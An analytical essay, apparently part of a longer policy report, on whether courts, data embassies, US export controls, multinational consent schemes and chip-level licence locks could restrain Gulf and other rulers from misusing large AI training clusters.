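Companies without political connections need courts more than companies that can turn to a friend in government. Yuhua Wang argues in *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* that authoritarian rulers respect the law when they need organized groups that have valuable, easily moved assets but no political connections.

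Wang found that Chinese courts were fairer in regions with many foreign investors than in regions where Chinese investors dominated. For example, he compares Guangdong and Jiangsu, two otherwise similar provinces. Russell (2017) explains in a review of Wang's book that Guangdong has more foreign investment and that foreign companies there pushed for better courts. The courts improved only in commercial cases.

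More recent research also suggests that judges respond to what investors can do for the region. *Persistent Overhaul or a Quick Fix* found that as Chinese regions lost more trade, judges favoured local parties less and became more likely to rule for foreign plaintiffs. Rulings were more likely to be impartial when foreign investors could learn more about the courts from them. By this logic, a sealed ruling on a security service's training run would be among the least likely to be fair, because investors would learn nothing from it.

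Fairer courts can be valuable to a national government. Shaoda Wang's *Judicial Independence Local Protectionism* estimates that a reform that made Chinese courts more independent raised outside investment in local firms by 8.4%, and that ending local favouritism nationwide could raise GDP by 1.9%. But this reform addressed local governments' influence over judges. It might help a company if a city shut down its cluster to protect a local competitor, but it would not help against an order from the party leadership, which also directs the courts.

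Yuhua Wang's conditions fit the Gulf's clusters better than China's. Chinese companies run most of the large clusters in China, and they have long dealt with officials directly. In the UAE, OpenAI and Oracle can move their engineers and future investment elsewhere, though they have less leverage once the buildings are up. Their partner G42 can reach the government without going to court because Tahnoun is its chairman.

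### The courts of the Gulf's financial zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are business districts with their own commercial laws and English-language courts. Federal law exempts them from the UAE's civil and commercial law but not its criminal law. The DIFC has its own statutes, many modelled on English law, while ADGM applies English common law directly. Many of the judges previously had careers in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries.

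Companies outside these zones can choose the zones' courts in their contracts. OpenAI and G42 could agree to take disputes about Stargate UAE to the ADGM court, even though the site lies outside the zone. A foreign judge would have some advantages as a keyholder over a member of Abu Dhabi's AI council, because she doesn't depend on the government for the rest of her career and obeying an improper order could damage her reputation at home. But the emirate's authorities appoint the judges for limited terms and can decline to renew hers.

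The ruler can also change the limits of the zones' legal independence. ADGM still writes its own rules on matters such as sensitive personal data, but a Dubai law on building contractors that took effect in January 2026 also applies inside the DIFC, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *What's Ahead For Digital And Data Regulation Across MENA* (2026). This shows that Dubai's ruler can extend his own laws into the zone when he wants to, although a law on contractors doesn't itself threaten the zone's independence.

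In September 2021, he went further and abolished the DIFC Arbitration Institute, which supported a centre where companies could settle disputes under rules developed with the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA). DLA Piper (2021) notes that the institute and the DIFC courts were both part of the same authority.

A ten-article decree abolished the institute and transferred its money, equipment, staff and cases to the Dubai International Arbitration Centre. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New life breathed into DIAC as axe falls on DIFC-LCIA*, the decree seemed to surprise even the LCIA and the Dubai centre replacing the institute. On the day the decree took effect, the institute's "former trustees" added their names to LCIA's *Statement Decree No 34 of 2021 concerning Dubai International Arbitration Centre* (2021), which said that talks with the government were under way.

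Companies kept their right to arbitration. Ashurst's *A New Era for Dubai Arbitrations* explains that existing agreements remained valid and only the body administering them changed. The aim was apparently to consolidate Dubai's arbitration, and none of these accounts suggests that the ruler was punishing anyone for a decision. He also left the courts in place.

For a compute key, though, the important thing is who holds it. If the abolished institute had held one, the same decree could have transferred the key to another body, along with the equipment and the staff who knew how to use it. Every commercial contract could have remained valid, so investors would have had little to complain about.

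### Letting another country's law govern the cluster

A host can also agree not to apply its own law inside a facility. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia made the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, and Monaco followed in 2021, according to *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025). Estonia and Monaco needed special agreements because the 1961 treaty that protects diplomatic missions was not thought to cover a stand-alone data centre.

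Estonia keeps copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg, where local officials can't enter the site without Estonia's approval, EnterpriseAM reports. This arrangement works between two small EU democracies, and Luxembourg has little to gain from breaking it. A frontier AI cluster might threaten its host government in a way that stored records can't.

Saudi Arabia would be a much harder case. In April 2025, its technology regulator, CST (2025), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft had still not become law in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). It offers foreign governments and companies three kinds of hub:

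| Hub | Who runs it | What the draft says about law and access |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's law applies, and Saudi officials may enter only in emergencies |
| Extended | A company, by agreement with Saudi Arabia and the foreign government | The foreign government's law applies |
| Virtual | A service provider in Saudi Arabia | Foreign courts have jurisdiction over customers' content, but Saudi authorities can intervene |

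Emergencies include national emergencies as well as fires, according to O'Connell (2025) in *KSA*. The authorities could "take action" in a virtual hub if they reasonably believed that customers' content might harm Saudi Arabia or another country, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

The Council of Ministers could also cancel any hub to protect national security or sovereignty. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman leads this council, so he could end an arrangement that is supposed to keep him out. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that in some cases the hub's legal protections would last for up to 120 days after a cancellation. In theory, this would be long enough to finish a three-month training run, but the government could still cut off the hub's electricity.

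If the Saudi government kept to the draft, it would have something like a veto key over the whole hub. If it seized the hub to start its own jobs, a foreign government might object strongly. But the draft would not cover clusters outside the hubs, such as those the state-owned company Humain uses for its cloud service.

Investors have already influenced the offer. According to Computer Weekly, analysts had expected the hub law to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export controls had blocked. But in 2025, before the law was enacted, Nvidia announced a deal to supply 18,000 advanced chips, which may have given the government less reason to finish the law.

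### Accepting work the host can't see

The better a data embassy protects its users, the less the host knows about what they do. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory company, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to run sensitive work in a country that isn't allowed to see it. He added that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, so the guest has reason for caution too.

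A state hosting databases mainly has to trust that the files are harmless, but a guest using a frontier cluster might be training a system to break into the host's own networks or help a rival overthrow its ruler. A host that can't inspect the jobs must either let everything run or close the whole facility on suspicion, so its veto would be of little use against a foreign operator or government that wanted to misuse the cluster.

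In January 2026, G42 offered governments its own version of a data embassy (G42, 2026). Agreements between states would decide whose law applied, and G42's subsidiary Core42 would enforce the agreed rules on access and data through its cloud systems. A foreign government that used the service in the UAE would rely on a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser to keep the UAE's security services out. G42 has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since a single breach could ruin the business if it were exposed.

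### An order to release a blocked cluster

A hypothetical cluster operates in a Gulf financial zone whose law requires a signature from the zone's court for every large training run. The ruler's security office wants to train a system that predicts which officials will turn against him. The foreign operator objects, and a foreign judge blocks the run. That evening, the security office orders the judge to release the cluster by morning.

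The foreign judge can sign, resign or refuse. If she signs, she keeps her job but may lose her reputation abroad. If she resigns, the ruler can appoint a more cooperative judge. If she refuses, she may lose her post and have to leave the country. She can probably find work elsewhere, so refusing is easier for her than for a local judge. She has no police to enforce her ruling. Her most useful step may be to publish her reasons before anyone can forbid it.

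The operator can cite the judge's ruling, refuse to start the job and send its engineers home. It can also demand compensation if its contract covers such orders. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that companies now negotiate in detail over who bears the cost of new regulation and who deals with the authorities. It also mentions Microsoft's promise to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud services. Such a promise gives customers more protection where judges don't take orders from a security office.

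Arbitrators abroad might award the operator money years later, but they couldn't stop the run that night. If the operator refuses, it could lose its site and local business, and its staff could be arrested, since the country's criminal law applies in the zone. If it obeys, foreign customers may conclude that their data and models aren't safe there.

The ruler can send police to the data centre, replace the judge, or quietly issue a decree that exempts national security work from needing the court's consent. He can also move the job to a cluster that his own company runs. With the same illustrative figures as before, a police raid would be obvious to every investor and cost him 0.9 × $5 billion = $4.5 billion. A quiet exemption would cost 0.1 × $5 billion = $500 million. If the run is worth $1 billion to him, he will issue the decree but won't send the police.

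The judge can change this calculation by making the dispute public. Singapore's government seemed to worry about a similar open objection from its president. If the judge's published ruling raises the chance that investors react from 0.1 to 0.4, the exemption would cost the ruler an expected $2 billion, and he would be better off giving up the run or moving it to another cluster. But a run that would keep him in power may be worth more to him than the whole $5 billion.

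## Can a foreign keyholder or locked hardware restrain the ruler?

A ruler who can replace a judge in his own financial zone has no such power over an export official in Washington. He doesn't appoint her, can't remove her by decree and can't have his police arrest her. She therefore passes three tests of independence (appointment, removal and punishment) that almost everyone inside his country fails. If she refuses him, he has to offer her government something or find chips elsewhere.

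How easily the ruler can bypass a foreign keyholder depends on where the chips are. While they are in the supplier's warehouse, she can keep them there. Once they are in a building guarded by his police, her refusal matters only if the people who run the chips respect it, if the chips stop working without her consent, or if he needs something else from her country.

The US government comes closest to holding such a key today, because companies need its permission to send advanced American chips to many countries.

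### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, grants these permissions. Its terms for the UAE took effect on 10 July 2026 and appear in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced chips still need a licence to enter the country, but the rule exempts many buyers:

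| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, with no end date |
| Eight US companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft | No licence needed, with no end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
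| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company |

If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their exemption. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't define a US company. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it leaves open whether the two would have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

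The expiry date gives Washington an occasion to refuse, much as annual budgets gave one to the English Parliament, but it applies only to G42 and Core42. The United States has exempted government agencies, the part of the state that could do most to entrench the ruler. A security agency in Abu Dhabi could buy chips without a licence for a system that predicts which officials might be disloyal, unless a separate American restriction on particular uses or users applied.

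Saudi Arabia has weaker rights to US chips than the UAE. In 2025, the US government allowed both G42 and Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Since then the UAE has gained a standing exemption, while Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that the licence "may be ephemeral". This puts Humain at a disadvantage but gives Washington more influence over the crown prince, because revoking one user's licence is easier than rewriting a rule that favours a close partner.

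### Chips on order and chips already delivered

If G42's exemption lapses on 7 April 2027, its existing chips will keep working, and the company will need permission only for new ones. BIS similarly explained in May 2026 that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

A ruler who loses access to new chips falls behind slowly. The capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months, so a cluster that matched the largest when deliveries stopped would still have 74% of the largest one's capacity three months later. He could therefore finish a three-month training run before the lack of new chips hurt him much. If he expected the run to keep him in power, he might accept the loss.

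A supplier can keep more influence over a ruler by delivering chips in instalments. Once it has shipped an order of 100,000 chips all at once, it has none left to withhold. If it ships 10,000 a month instead, it can still withhold 90,000 after the first delivery. This influence shrinks with each shipment and recovers only when the ruler wants the next generation of chips.

For now, a Gulf ruler has few places to buy AI chips without American approval. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia's, according to EnterpriseAM. Huawei makes AI chips without American permission, but the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough of them for AI training in China. If Huawei could export large numbers of good chips, a Gulf ruler could bypass Washington much more easily.

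### The rule on renting overseas clusters

In November 2026, the US government extended its control to chips already delivered. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other restricted countries.

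The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review explains that an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

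If a data centre starts serving such a customer after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for the new use. Operators who were already serving these customers must get one by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule also covers operators who had no part in importing the chips, including US companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator who ignores the rule may lose access to future chips, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or worse export terms.

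The rule may already be slowing Chinese developers down. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu's next model, expected in November, could be delayed until 2027 or later, partly because of the restrictions. VOA also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These forecasts come from unnamed people, but they suggest that a foreign government can influence who uses a cluster without sending anyone to the site.

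The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. If an American court ruled that BIS had exceeded its authority, separation of powers in the United States would weaken American control over clusters abroad.

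Even if the rule survives, it wouldn't stop a Gulf ruler from using a cluster against his own people. It restricts customers from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries, and is not aimed at the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It also doesn't require anyone to describe each training run to the US government. A veto key for individual jobs would need a different rule, under which American officials judged the purpose of each run.

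### Could a foreign operator refuse an order?

An American company that runs a cluster abroad has to obey American law as well as the host country's. This gives the US government what Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for regulating something outside its territory.

To estimate how many clusters have such a hook, the researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries in 2024 and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Few projects had published chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

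| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has a legal claim to regulate 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76% of the total. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate, which could be too high because the data undercount China. The data also predate Stargate UAE.

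An operator with a legal claim may still be unable to refuse the host. At Stargate UAE, for example, OpenAI and Oracle could withhold what they keep abroad, such as software updates, technical support and models not stored on site, but Abu Dhabi has the building, the electricity, the police and perhaps the chips.

If the ruler wanted to run OpenAI's latest model for his security service, OpenAI might be able to refuse by keeping the model outside the country or storing it in a form that only staff abroad could unlock. If he only wanted the chips, his own engineers could take over the site and train a different model or run one that anyone can download. A refusal would delay him and make him rely on skilled help, and he might damage the cluster, but he could probably start the job eventually.

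The operator could also let only people outside the country approve large jobs, so that arresting a local engineer would not produce a signature. But the ruler could still detain the engineer to pressure her employer, and the employer might give in.

A law in the operator's home country can make it easier to refuse a ruler. An operator that would be prosecuted in the United States for complying can tell the ruler that it has no choice, so he can't blame it for an unfriendly decision. The November rule gives operators this excuse when a Chinese company wants to rent a cluster. Neither that rule nor the July one requires an American operator to refuse a run that would help the UAE's rulers monitor their own officials, so OpenAI or Oracle would have to take responsibility for refusing.

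Companies do sometimes refuse governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But the data was reportedly in the Netherlands, where Israel's government couldn't send police to the data centre. Microsoft also acted only after the press coverage and protests by its own employees, neither of which is likely when a Gulf security service runs a secret job.

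### Locks inside the chips

If a chip needed foreign consent to keep working, no engineer would have to defy the ruler to stop it. In the simplest version, the chip receives an allowance of computation, counts down as it runs and stops at zero unless the keyholder sends a new signed licence.

The length of each licence determines what the keyholder can stop. If a licence covers 30 days, a three-month run needs two renewals, and the keyholder can stop it a third of the way through by refusing the first. A 100-day licence would let the run finish before it needed renewal. Even a 30-day licence would be too long to stop a ruler from using a finished model during a three-day coup like the Soviet one of 1991.

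Ansari describes three ways to build such a meter:

- Engineers could adapt the counters that Nvidia's H100 chips already have for measuring their own activity. This would be the cheapest option, but the counters were made for finding faults and would be the weakest against someone determined to cheat.
- Chipmakers could spread thousands of small locks across each chip, each with its own allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.
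- A separate processor in a sealed case could supervise everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This would be easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and one successful attack could defeat it.

Only the counters exist today, and nobody has turned them into a secure licence system. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work began now, the locks would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Chips a ruler had bought before then would have no lock.

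Location checks are further along, since Nvidia already has a tool that verifies where some of its chips are. These checks could reveal that a ruler had moved chips from an inspected campus to a site inside a mountain. They can't show what the chips are doing, and Nvidia's tool doesn't switch the chips off.

A meter that counts operations has a similar weakness, because the same number could train a model that designs medicines or one that finds dissidents. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even with a perfect version, the keyholder would learn only that training was under way and would still have to find out its purpose.

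A government that has the chips in its own laboratories can also spend years trying to break the locks. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can defeat, and compares this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that states don't divert nuclear material. But evidence of tampering doesn't stop the job. Somebody has to see it and punish the ruler, most likely by withholding further chips.

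Several people who design or study these controls, including Sastry and colleagues, worry that governments would misuse them. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would help hackers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose them, but anyone who stole the signing key could disable chips in many countries at once.

Short licences make it easier for a foreign keyholder to coerce the host country. If a country's hospitals and banks run on chips that need a new licence every day, the keyholder can shut them down within a day over a trade dispute. A host ruler could also copy the technology and have his own ministry license every chip in the country, which would let him turn off a critic's computers remotely. Locked hardware restrains him only if someone he cannot control issues the licences.

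### What the foreign government wants

A foreign keyholder may be independent of the ruler and still have no interest in protecting his people. The July rule's stated reasons for giving the UAE better terms are the country's help against Iran, its trade and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The November rule is meant to keep advanced AI from foreign armies and intelligence services that threaten the United States. An official who applied both rules perfectly could approve chips for a Gulf government to use in domestic surveillance, because keeping a friendly ruler in power may suit Washington.

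The tests of independence also leave out rewards. A ruler who can't dismiss a foreign official may be able to make her superiors richer. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal, according to EnterpriseAM. Democratic members of Congress have questioned whether the deal influenced American approvals of chips for the UAE. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, they said they would investigate if they won Congress. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports that Democrats will take control in January.

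EnterpriseAM's account gives no evidence that the investment changed any decision, and the July rule gives other reasons for the exemptions. But a keyholder's independence is in doubt if the ruler's country has financial ties to the family of the president she serves. Congress may be able to find out what happened, which a legislature in Abu Dhabi could not do. It would be investigating, though, after the UAE had gained its exemptions and perhaps after chips had arrived.

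American policy also changes quickly:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes a worldwide system of chip licences |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the system |
| January 2026 | BIS changes how it reviews licences for certain advanced chips |
| July 2026 | BIS exempts the UAE's government, G42 and eight US companies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of overseas clusters to Chinese companies |

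On 20 November, the day after the last of these rules took effect, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National. Four months earlier, his administration had exempted eight such companies, partly so that they could build in the UAE. The Commerce Department normally writes export rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that officials disagreed about the rule.

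Washington's threat to stop chip deliveries restrains the ruler only if he can predict what will trigger it. Suppose he would lose $5 billion if deliveries stopped. If the chance of that is 10% when he behaves well and 80% when he abuses the cluster, abuse adds $3.5 billion (0.7 × $5 billion) to his expected loss. If policy is so erratic that the chance is 50% either way, behaving well does not reduce his expected loss.

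Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects more continuity. He told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other so much that a complete reversal is hard to imagine, even under a Democratic Congress. Continuity would make the chip supply more predictable but a threat to cut it off less believable.

### Spreading the key among several countries

One answer to these problems is to give keys to several foreign governments. Those governments would need to control something the ruler can't easily replace, or he could ignore them. The best candidates are probably the countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

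Suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of winning over any one of these governments with money or favours, and a government that he hasn't won over will refuse a harmful run. Suppose also that each government approves a harmless run 90% of the time and refuses the rest through caution, delay or unrelated disputes. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Consent needed | Harmful run goes ahead | Harmless run goes ahead |
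|---|---|---|
| One foreign government | 30% | 90% |
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

With these numbers, requiring approval from four of the five governments gives more protection than a single foreign key and blocks fewer harmless runs. Unanimity gives the most protection but blocks 40% of harmless runs. The real advantage of the four-of-five rule would be smaller, because these governments wouldn't decide independently. Four of them rely on the United States for their defence, and a US president who wanted to help the ruler could pressure them.

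No existing arrangement requires a foreign keyholder's consent for each computing job, and a Gulf ruler would accept one only if he got something in return, such as a reliable supply of chips. He would also point out that American clusters have no foreign keyholder.

### Vetoes between rivals

China's leaders would be much less likely to accept an American key. They told companies to avoid Nvidia's H200 even after Washington had allowed its export, and they want Chinese chips in state-funded data centres. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for location tracking in chips, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained back doors. Nvidia denied that it did.

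American pressure also gives China a reason to stop needing any foreign key. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on its chips, and Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects American models to extend their lead in the near term but thinks the change could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

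China might consider an arrangement in which each country could veto the other's largest runs. Ansari reviews several related proposals, including a treaty under which states would verify each other's compliance and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on computing work with offline licences and registers of chips. All of them need more reliable hardware than anyone has built.

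A mutual veto would restrain a ruler in a way that no domestic body can, because his rival has every reason to look for dangers in his plans, but also to refuse harmless ones. Suppose each country gains 10 from its own run and loses 4 when the other's run goes ahead. If each consents to the other's run, both get 10 − 4 = 6. A country that refuses while the other consents gets the full 10. Refusing also saves it 4 if the other refuses, so in a single round both refuse and get nothing.

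They can do better if the game continues. A country that cheats gains 10 once and then nothing, because the other stops consenting, while a country that keeps consenting gets 6 every round. Cooperation is worthwhile if each side values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one, which patient governments might well do.

But if the runs have great military value, the other country's run might reduce each side's payoff by 12 instead of 4. If both consent, each ends up with 10 − 12 = −2, so both prefer to block every run, however patient they are. People who want to halt the most dangerous AI development might welcome this deadlock, but it would also give each government a strong reason to build a secret cluster or to use Chinese or American chips without the lock.

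Each country would have to learn enough about the other's plans to judge whether a run posed a threat, but neither would want to reveal military secrets. Either could also withhold consent to win a concession on something else, much as Beijing could with rare earths in 2025.

The population of either country would get only incidental protection. Washington would probably refuse a Chinese run that might help China's navy in a war over Taiwan. It would have less reason to refuse one that helped the party choose which of its own officials to purge, and it might drop its objection in exchange for China's consent to an American run.
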